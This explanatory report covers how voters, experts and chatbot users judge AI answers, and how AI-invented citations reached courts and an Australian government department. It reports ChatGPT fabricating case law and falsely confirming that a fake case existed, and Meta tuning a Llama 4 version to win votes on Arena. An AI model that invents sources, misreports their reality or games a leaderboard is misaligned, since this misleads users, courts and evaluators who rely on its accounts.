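Some of the ratings used to train reward models come from public voting sites. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes show what people like in answers to their own questions, on a far larger scale than any experiment, but voters don't mark answers as right or wrong.

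### From votes to rankings

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The same formula links a reward model's scores to people's choices, but here each score, β, belongs to a whole AI model instead of a single answer. The site uses the scores that best fit all the votes. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so their scores should differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Because the scores are fitted to all pairings together, the method can also rank two models that voters have never compared directly.

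### Adding length and formatting to the formula

A model can win because its answers are better or because they are longer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 analysis by the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate the two by adding style terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature. LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of their lengths. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then "normalized" the result, which usually means expressing it in standard deviations.

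The coefficient for length was 0.249. If two models have equal scores and similarly formatted answers, an answer one standard deviation longer should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56%, of the votes. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, the two answers could be 650 and 350 words long.

Style control uses this estimate to adjust the scores. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Length then accounts for 0.249 of the 0.41 difference between their scores, and A would win only about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. The method can separate the effect of length from that of the model because real models' answers vary in length from question to question.

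Formatting mattered much less than length. The coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

Length and formatting had small effects on single votes, but adjusting for them changed the ranking a good deal. After LMSYS made the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed first.

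LMSYS warned that these are correlations. A longer answer may include an explanation that makes it better, and the formula would count that improvement as an effect of length. The votes are consistent with the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found when they kept the answer fixed, but they can't measure how much of the 0.249 comes from length itself.

### How Arena handles style and accuracy now

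Arena still uses style control, apparently as the default for its main text ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has used unadjusted scores by default since August 2025, because style had different effects there. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026, it corrected for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, which it had found in comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. This preference clearly shows voters responding to a cue unrelated to an answer's quality.

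In July 2026, Arena also began to measure accuracy directly. In *Factuality in the Arena*, Arena acknowledges that votes may miss factual errors because checking claims is slow. It had AI search agents check more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 pairs of answers. The agents rated 87% of the claims in ordinary text answers as true, and 89% of those in search answers. Text answers averaged five checkable claims and search answers nearly ten, so there were about two false claims in every three text answers and about one in every search answer. Answers on law and government were the least accurate.

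Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's accuracy and its popularity with voters. Models from nearly every developer had become more popular over time, but OpenAI was the only developer whose main models had also become steadily more accurate. The correlation is weak partly because a model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, which voters dislike. Arena compared whole models, so its finding doesn't show how often voters picked the less accurate of two answers.

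Users can now switch on a ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that accuracy alone would be a poor guide, because an answer that makes no claims is perfectly accurate but useless.

### A competitor's attack on public voters

Surge AI has called Arena's rankings fundamentally broken. The company sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they lose faith in free public votes. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan is nearly twice as large. The voter could have caught this error with simple arithmetic, so the problem was probably carelessness more than lack of knowledge.

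The 52% is not an error rate, because people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Surge AI also describes only two of the votes in detail and doesn't explain how it judged the others. It gives no data for its claim that voters spend two seconds on each comparison.

Surge AI's other main example is Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that did well on the site in 2025 with a version tuned to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and said it was updating its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately, so they can learn which version voters prefer before releasing one.

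Arena argues that style deserves some reward because a chatbot has to communicate well, and that evaluations should reflect ordinary users' experience as well as expert opinion. It publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that others can check the results. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells evaluations to AI developers.

### Citations that don't support the claim

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. They collected about 12,650 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. Voters preferred longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209).

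To test whether voters cared if citations supported the claims, the researchers had an AI model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims. The model then classified the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supported claims and 0.27 for the number with irrelevant citations. If these features are also measured in standard deviations, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind of claim should win about 57% of votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

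Voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking whether they supported the claims. In Li and Aral's experiment, broken and invented links similarly raised trust. But an answer with more cited claims also contains more claims, and voters may have liked the extra content. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim also differed only slightly from the source. The result for contradictions is even weaker, because a sample of this size could easily miss a modest penalty.

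Voters' choices were not random, since three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, and chance would give 50%. Voters also seem to have valued what web search can add. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in ordinary chat, hiding the citations. Neither version won significantly more votes overall, but voters preferred the one with search when they had asked for a fact. Its answers tended to contain more precise figures, dates and names, and a lay reader can notice that precision without knowing whether the details are right.

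### Researchers voting on scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar site for questions about scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to study. It began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and later opened to others. By January 2026, it had 20,832 votes. Both models in a comparison received the same passages from scientific papers and wrote answers with citations.

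The coefficient for length was 0.141, less than half that in Search Arena, and that for the number of citations was only 0.039. The larger difference from Search Arena was in how voters responded to the content of citations. Citations that supported the answer made it more likely to win (0.155), while irrelevant or contradicting ones made it less likely to win (−0.154). Zhao and colleagues, who also used an AI model to classify the citations, conclude that their voters clearly prefer relevant and correctly attributed ones.

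Expert votes are not always reliable either. A second researcher in a closely related field judged 400 of the comparisons and agreed with the first 82% of the time. The researchers also reviewed 150 votes from the wider scientific community. They didn't know the subject well enough to judge 17 of them and considered 12 of the remaining 133 wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also read 200 comparisons, mainly in engineering, to see why voters liked OpenAI's o3 model. Its answers explained the cited papers in more detail, covered more points, used more precise terminology and had a clearer structure. A lay reader could notice most of these strengths, but would find it hard to tell whether the terminology was precise or merely technical.

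### A second look at the same votes

In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Eight citations spread evenly over four papers score 2. If five of the eight go to one paper and the other three papers get one each, the score is about 1.5.

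An answer with one standard deviation more diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. The citation result compares answers with the same diversity, so voters may have disliked answers that cited the same few papers repeatedly. It doesn't mean that an answer would lose votes by adding a new source.

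In their reanalysis, Hou and colleagues found that longer answers were slightly less likely to win, by 1.2 points, but the effect was not statistically significant. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they adjusted for how much each answer said that the other didn't. This additional content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points. Longer answers may therefore have won votes in the original analysis partly because they contained more information.

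Expert votes sometimes favour longer answers, though. Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions with ratings by annotators with PhD-level training. There, an answer one standard deviation longer was 21.4 points more likely to win. Annotators again preferred fewer, more diverse citations. They also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, which a careful lay reader could notice too. All 169 comparisons were between the same two models, so the large effect of length may reflect those models more than experts' general preferences.

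### Clinicians' votes and their reasons

In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions and compared answers from 12 models. Most of the clinicians were doctors, and the site checks the credentials of users in the United States. Half of the comparisons took 55 seconds or longer.

Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and only about a tenth concerned references. Some comments identified errors that take training to detect. One clinician rejected both answers about a microscope image because one had invented a feature of the cells and the other had mistaken brain tissue for liver. But fewer than 10% of the preferences came with a reason, and clinicians who chose on accuracy may still have written about detail.

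The answers that clinicians preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. Length was no longer a significant predictor after Wu and colleagues adjusted for formatting and citations, so they argue that clinicians value something more than extra text. But the adjusted coefficient for length was 0.118, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.073 to 0.322. That range includes the coefficient of 0.249 for Arena's public voters, so clinicians may care about length as much as those voters do.

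Formatting had a clearer effect, even though these voters had medical training. The coefficient for bold text was 0.631, so an answer with one standard deviation more of it should win about 65% of the votes. Bold text may help a busy doctor find the main point, or it may be more common in answers that are better for other reasons. Lists had a negative coefficient (−0.399).

### Expertise or different questions

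| | Arena, 2024 | Search Arena | SciArena | MedArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone | Anyone | Mostly researchers | Clinicians |
| Coefficient for length | 0.249 | 0.334 | 0.141 | 0.118 (not significant) |
| Votes won by an answer one standard deviation longer | 56% | 58% | 54% | 53% |
| Coefficient for bold text | 0.019 | Not reported | Formatting removed | 0.631 |

The expert sites have lower coefficients for length, which would fit with experts relying less on surface cues, but the sites differ in other ways too. Each coefficient is per standard deviation of length, so it depends on how much the answers on that site vary in length. SciArena's answers all followed the same plain format and drew on the same papers, so one standard deviation there may be a smaller difference in length than in Search Arena. The sites also offered different models and adjusted for different features.

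The effect of length on votes also depends on the type of question. Within Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.156 when people asked for a fact, compared with 0.334 overall. Different questions can therefore produce a gap among public voters almost as large as the one between Search Arena and SciArena. Question type probably doesn't explain the gap between the two arenas, though, because SciArena's users mostly asked for explanations and overviews, for which a longer answer is often more useful.

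In MedArena, clinicians' reasons for their votes also varied with the task. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for questions about clinical documents, while clarity and presentation made up 60% for questions about communicating with patients. These preferences are sensible. For example, a doctor explaining a seizure drug to a patient needs clear wording and already knows enough to correct a mistake.

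Like other preferences, these votes can't show how many errors people catch unless someone has also marked which answers are wrong. Voters can usually declare a tie or reject both answers, but SciArena's voters rejected both in fewer than 3% of comparisons. Choosing an answer also doesn't mean the voter believes everything in it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians could prefer persuasive but wrong answers.

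To separate the effect of expertise from that of question type, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to lay readers and experts. Public voting sites aren't built for this, because each person votes on answers to their own question and usually nobody else sees the pair.

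## What users question in recorded conversations

Most chatbot users, unlike voters on a comparison site, aren't there to judge answers, so records of their conversations show how often people question an answer without being asked to. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message.

The pairs come from 98,007 conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users chose to make public. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Both collections start in April 2023, and the newest conversations are from October 2025.

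### Accepting, checking and challenging

In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user's reply engaged with it. Biswas and Lin sorted these replies into three groups. They illustrate the groups with an invented answer, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is *checking*. One who replies "The notice says Monday" is *challenging*, whether or not Monday is right. One who carries on without questioning the answer is *accepting*. A reply that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as challenging.

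Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

An AI model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, labelled each reply after reading it, the answer before it and some of the earlier conversation. One person then reviewed 200 replies from each group without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. If all the replies wrongly labelled "accepting" were really checks or challenges, the true share of replies that check or challenge would be around 40%, not 28.7%. No second person labelled the same replies, so it isn't clear how consistently people would sort them into these groups.

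The share of all answers that users question is probably lower, because the analysis leaves out every answer that got no reply, including the last one in a conversation, which may be the one the user acts on. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that users sent only one message in 63% of 100,000 WildChat conversations.

### Appeals to authority without links

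Biswas and Lin also used word lists to search the answers, and flagged 31.9% as invoking an outside authority with phrases such as "research suggests". Only 1.33% of answers gave an explicit web address, and the flagged answers were barely more likely than others to include one. A reviewer read about 20 of the flagged answers and found that only two thirds really invoked an authority. After correcting for this, such appeals were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

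The shortage of links may come partly from how the collections store conversations. Perplexity is a search tool that shows its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the collection contain a web address. The records store some of its sources separately, but about 40% of its answers with citation-like wording have no source in the record, though users may have seen one on their screens. The 1.33% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often users had a source to open.

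### Which answers drew questions

The table compares how often users checked or challenged answers, relative to accepting them, when the answers had a given feature and when they didn't. A figure of 1.10 means that if 20 users check or challenge an answer without the feature for every 100 who accept it, 22 would do so for an answer with the feature. The figures are adjusted for topic, answer length, AI system and point in the conversation.

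| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Gives a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests checking or confirming the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Invokes research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses confidence | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |

Most features were linked to both kinds of question, checking and challenging. Only uncertainty was linked significantly more strongly to checking, and by just 6%.

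The link varied by task. When a conversation began with a request for technical help, answers that expressed uncertainty drew more checks (up 1.3 percentage points) and fewer challenges (down 2.9 points). When it began with a search for information, such answers drew about 8% more checks and 8% more challenges, relative to accepting. For practical guidance, which probably includes many questions about health, uncertainty was not significantly linked to either. Biswas and Lin did not test whether the differences between tasks could be due to chance.

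These results point in the same direction as the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people were less likely to agree with an AI that said "I'm not sure, but". The link is much weaker here, though. The hedges in the experiment opened the answer, while in the conversation records a single "may be" anywhere in a long answer counted as a hedge. Kim's participants also responded to hedges by searching the web, which would not show up in these records.

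The result for links seems to contradict the experiments and votes in which even irrelevant citations made answers more appealing. However, a sceptical user who asks for a source may get a link and then ask another question about it, so links could be associated with questioning without causing it. A chatbot may also hedge more on hard questions, whose answers users would question anyway. To show whether links or hedging cause questioning, an experiment would have to vary them while keeping the question the same.

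The features were poor predictors of what a user would do next. A statistical model using only them scored 0.55 at telling the three kinds of reply apart, where 0.5 is chance. A model using only the type of request and the point in the conversation scored 0.59.

In WildChat, users questioned 34.8% of answers by a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, compared with 20.1% of those by one version of GPT-3.5, an older model. They may have brought harder problems to the better model, or become more sceptical over time.

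Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of this difference came from differences between conversations. Some people or problems lead to questions throughout a conversation, so few conversations are close to the average of 28.7%.

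### Finished-looking documents and apps

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined whether people question Claude less when it produces an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. It covered 9,830 conversations with several exchanges from 20–26 January 2026, of which 1,209 included an artifact. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4, to record whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use.

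| Share of conversations in which the user... | With an artifact | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Clarified the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | 94.1% | 84.5% |

People making artifacts gave more instructions but questioned the result less. The samples are large enough that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Overall, people who refined their work questioned Claude's reasoning far more often than those who didn't (17.9% compared with 3.2%). People making artifacts refined more, so they should have questioned the reasoning slightly more than others, and refinement can't explain why they questioned it less.

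Anthropic offers three possible explanations. People may take a polished result as a sign that the work is finished, which would mean they are judging by appearance here too. Accuracy may matter less in these tasks, for example when someone is designing the layout of an app. Or people may test the result outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The comparison doesn't adjust for the type of task, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

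Anthropic studied its own product with its own model, and the report describes no human check of that model's labels. The finding about artifacts is not favorable to Claude, but Anthropic also advises people to stay in the conversation and ask follow-up questions, which would increase use of the product. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample probably leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI. The sample also excluded people who took the first answer and left.

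### Checking outside the chat

Neither study had data on what people did outside the conversation. A user whom Biswas and Lin counted as accepting an answer may have looked it up first, or may have doubted it and moved on. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reports browsing data showing that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to another site, as did 1.3% of messages in July 2025. These figures may miss people who opened a new tab and searched for themselves.

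People also seldom follow links in search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data that 900 US adults agreed to share. They clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to a passage quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. Many of those searches may have been too trivial to check. But in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students opened few references even when asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. Similarly, most participants in the experiment with GPT-4o's answers never opened a source.

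Users seem to question a chatbot's answer in the chat more often than they open a source, although the figures come from different groups of people. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same system that gave the original answer. Asking may not help much, since follow-up questions seldom changed people's final answers in the June 2024 study of ChatGPT users.

### Whether users question the wrong answers

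Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were correct, so their 28.7% can't be turned into a false positive rate. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong and users question 29, those 29 could include nearly all of the wrong answers or none of them. Users can also "correct" an answer that was already right.

Potts and Sudhof studied how often users react when something goes wrong. They used AI models to look for failures in the 100,000 WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user showed no sign of noticing. This figure includes conversations that ended after one answer, which gave the user little chance to react. In longer conversations, users showed no sign of noticing 50% of the failures.

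These figures depend on labels assigned by AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the final labels, but two models can make the same mistake, and they agreed less about which conversations contained factual errors. "Failure" includes fluent replies that miss what the user wanted, as well as wrong answers.

Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern still held by having newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old questions. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no users saw the new answers, so none could have reacted to them.

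Users who are skilled with chatbots seem to react to failures more often. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a second study of WildChat, used an AI model to rate users' skill. The most skilled group visibly reacted to 59% of the failures in their conversations, and the least skilled group to 12%. The comparison is partly circular, because the model judged skill by behaviour such as pushing back and asking for changes. The ratings also measure skill with AI rather than knowledge of the subject, so a lawyer who rarely uses chatbots could score low and still spot a legal error.

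The same study found over 200,000 transcripts in the newer version of WildChat that seem to come from an automated agent in a gaming chat group. Biswas and Lin used that version too, so some of their "users" may not have been ordinary people. ShareChat has a different bias, since people may publish a conversation because the answer was impressive or absurd.

Neither collection records whether users had training in the subject, so neither allows a direct comparison of lay readers with experts. The closest evidence is the differences between subjects. Of the ten most common subjects that Potts and Sudhof compared, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can run the code to see if it works. Medicine and law were not among the ten.

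## Cases in which unchecked AI work reached clients and courts

Records of conversations rarely show whether an answer was wrong. But when someone sends AI-written work to a court or a client, other people read it, and sometimes one of them looks up a reference and finds that it doesn't exist. Court orders and official letters about three such cases record who checked the work, how they checked it, and what the errors cost.

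### Invented judgments in a New York court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, prepared a reply. Schwartz wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT instead, assuming it was "like a super search engine". It generated fake cases when he asked for ones that supported his argument.

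Schwartz had no licence to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca testified that he had read it for "a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He read none of the cases it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found didn't support the argument. The court couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies, but he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

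The excerpts had judges' names, docket numbers and citations in the usual format, but Castel called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish". That excerpt began with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Varghese, then described the claims of Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. A careful reader with no legal training could have noticed that the plaintiff had changed.

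On 25 May, 12 weeks after the filing, Schwartz first admitted that he had used ChatGPT. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, and wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

### A $110,000 penalty in Oregon

Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for control of the family's winery and sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. A California lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, represented her for free. *Oregon AI Sanction*, by the legal-data company Vaquill, traces the case through the court's orders.

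Brigandi's side filed a brief with two nonexistent cases on 31 January 2025. The brothers' lawyers pointed them out on 4 April and suggested that an AI had invented them. On the same day, Brigandi's side filed a second brief with seven more. A third brief, on 2 May, contained another six. Together the briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed eight invented quotations to real sources.

Judge Mark Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500, using rates an Oregon appeals court had set: $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. He also ordered Brigandi and the local lawyer on the case, Timothy Murphy, to pay $94,704 of the brothers' legal fees. Clarke reasoned that a lawyer who faced only fixed fines might decide that leaving the research to a chatbot was worth the risk. As of October 2026, the $110,204 total was the largest penalty Vaquill could find among US cases in the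 main public database of such decisions.

Clarke also dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently, without deciding whether they had merit. He held her partly responsible because of unrebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Brigandi has since told the court that he never used AI. If Clarke is right, a client without legal training produced the text and a lawyer filed it without checking it.

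### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Newsday (2025) reported that the contract was worth A$440,000. The department published Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website that month.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen invented items attributed to his colleagues in Deloitte's report, according to Accounting Times. He told journalists, and one of them contacted the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date. Letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include the journalist's list of problems. Deloitte had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one on five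 pages, and Crawford had confirmed that neither existed.

Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The journalist wrote that Deloitte had used the article to justify a set of design principles, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. To notice that, a checker would have to read the article and understand its argument, not just search for the title.

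Deloitte acknowledged in a letter to the finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code. The department complained that Deloitte had described the errors as poorly transcribed citations and never told it that AI was the cause. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's value, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

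The department published a corrected version in early October. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Deloitte had removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten its summary of the court case. Deloitte said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since much of the report analysed a computer system. But if so, the invented references gave the report authority without supporting its conclusions.

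### Professionals who skipped an easy check

| | Mata v. Avianca | Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the work | A federal court and the opposing lawyers | A federal court and the opposing lawyers | A government department, then the public |
| What they could inspect | The citations, and later excerpts of the invented cases | The citations and quotations | The full report and its references |
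| Who raised the alarm | The opposing lawyers | The opposing lawyers | An outside academic |
| How they found the error | They searched for the cases | They identified two nonexistent cases | He found invented items attributed to colleagues |
| Time until the alarm | 2 weeks | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Money | $5,000 fine | $110,204 in fines and fees | A$97,587 demanded back |

Anyone can type a citation into a free website and see whether the case exists, so a lack of legal training can't explain why these lawyers missed the invented ones. Schwartz knew about such sites, and he had searched for the Varghese case. When he couldn't find it, he told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Castel found that Schwartz had given contradictory accounts of when and why he asked, and didn't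 believe all of his testimony.

Expertise mattered to some extent. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but in state courts, and his lawyers said the federal bankruptcy question was completely unfamiliar to him. He was close to a lay reader on that question, which may be why the nonsense in the excerpts didn't alert him.

A second reader adds little protection if they assume the first one checked, and other people in these cases relied on someone else to check. LoDuca relied on Schwartz. Murphy gave Brigandi's first brief a cursory look three days after Brigandi filed it, and didn't review the later ones. The employment department had paid Deloitte for expert advice, and presumably expected it to have read its own sources.

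Some lawyers kept filing false citations after a warning. Brigandi's third brief came four weeks after his opponents had identified the first two invented cases. In another New York case, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that when the judge asked the lawyer responsible to explain, his response included more false citations. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised that it wouldn't happen again and then repeated the offence. None of them could still have believed that every citation was safe to file unchecked. It is more plausible that they lacked the time to check or didn't want to spend it, though court records seldom show how busy a lawyer was.

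Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, but they miss some too. Reason describes a Mississippi case in which both sides cited nonexistent cases. Some courts now admonish lawyers who fail to report fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). Judges can also be deceived. In *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, Belanger (2025) reported that Georgia appeal judges threw out an order by a trial judge who had apparently relied on fake cases.

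### The count of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, maintains the main public list of these cases. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes a case only when a court or tribunal has explicitly found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. He makes exceptions, which he calls a judgment call, for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

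Most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill's count of the United States entries on 12 October 2026 gives a more exact split for that country.

| US entries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
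| All entries | 1,492 | 100% |

About 20 entries involve neither group, and one involves both. The list includes warnings, so not every entry led to a punishment. Among the 158 lawyer entries with a dollar amount, the median was $3,000, so the Oregon penalty is far from typical.

Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so the split doesn't show that lawyers are more careful. But lawyers appear in nearly four in ten US entries, so the problem clearly extends beyond people without legal training. Specialised tools haven't solved it either. Courts named the AI tool in only 117 of the lawyer entries, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involved a product sold to lawyers.

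The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The recent figures may still rise as he finds more decisions, which can come many months after the filing. In the Couvrette case, for example, Clarke's first order came more than ten months after the first faulty brief. The decline could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot.

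### Wrong arguments with real sources

Invented citations are the most common error in Charlotin's list, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), though misrepresented precedents are also frequent. This ranking may partly reflect how easy each error is to catch. Hicks, who writes for a non-profit that runs a free citation search, matches each type of error to the check that would reveal it. A search exposes a case that doesn't exist. Someone has to read a real case carefully to find that it doesn't support the point. A citator, a service that tracks whether decisions are still good law, shows whether a later court overturned a case. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice that a brief concedes a point the client could have won.

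An order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania suggests how many errors opposing lawyers can miss. The judge found eight places in a single motion where lawyers had cited cases that didn't support their claims, came from the wrong jurisdiction or didn't contain the words quoted. The judge waited to see how the other side would respond, and its lawyers flagged only one problem, a quotation that didn't appear in the cited opinion. They may have noticed others and not mentioned them, but the one they reported could be found with a text search.

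Removing an invented reference can make an error harder to catch, because a reader who sees only the corrected version has fewer signs that something is wrong. After his opponents complained, Brigandi filed new versions of his briefs without the nonexistent cases, but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer corrected invented quotations by deleting the quotation marks, but left the false descriptions of the cases unchanged.

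As models improve, their errors may become harder to notice. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases they cited were real, and the errors could look like ordinary legal writing. The UK adults who preferred GPT-4o's legal advice to lawyers' would have had little chance of noticing such mistakes.

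### Why caught cases give no error rate

A case enters the database only if AI invents something, somebody notices, and a court addresses it in a decision. Errors in a contract, a letter to a landlord or a dispute that settles early will rarely reach a court decision. When his list had 206 cases, Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). In November 2026 he told Robert that there weren't that many, all things considered, and that he didn't see invented material as a major problem.

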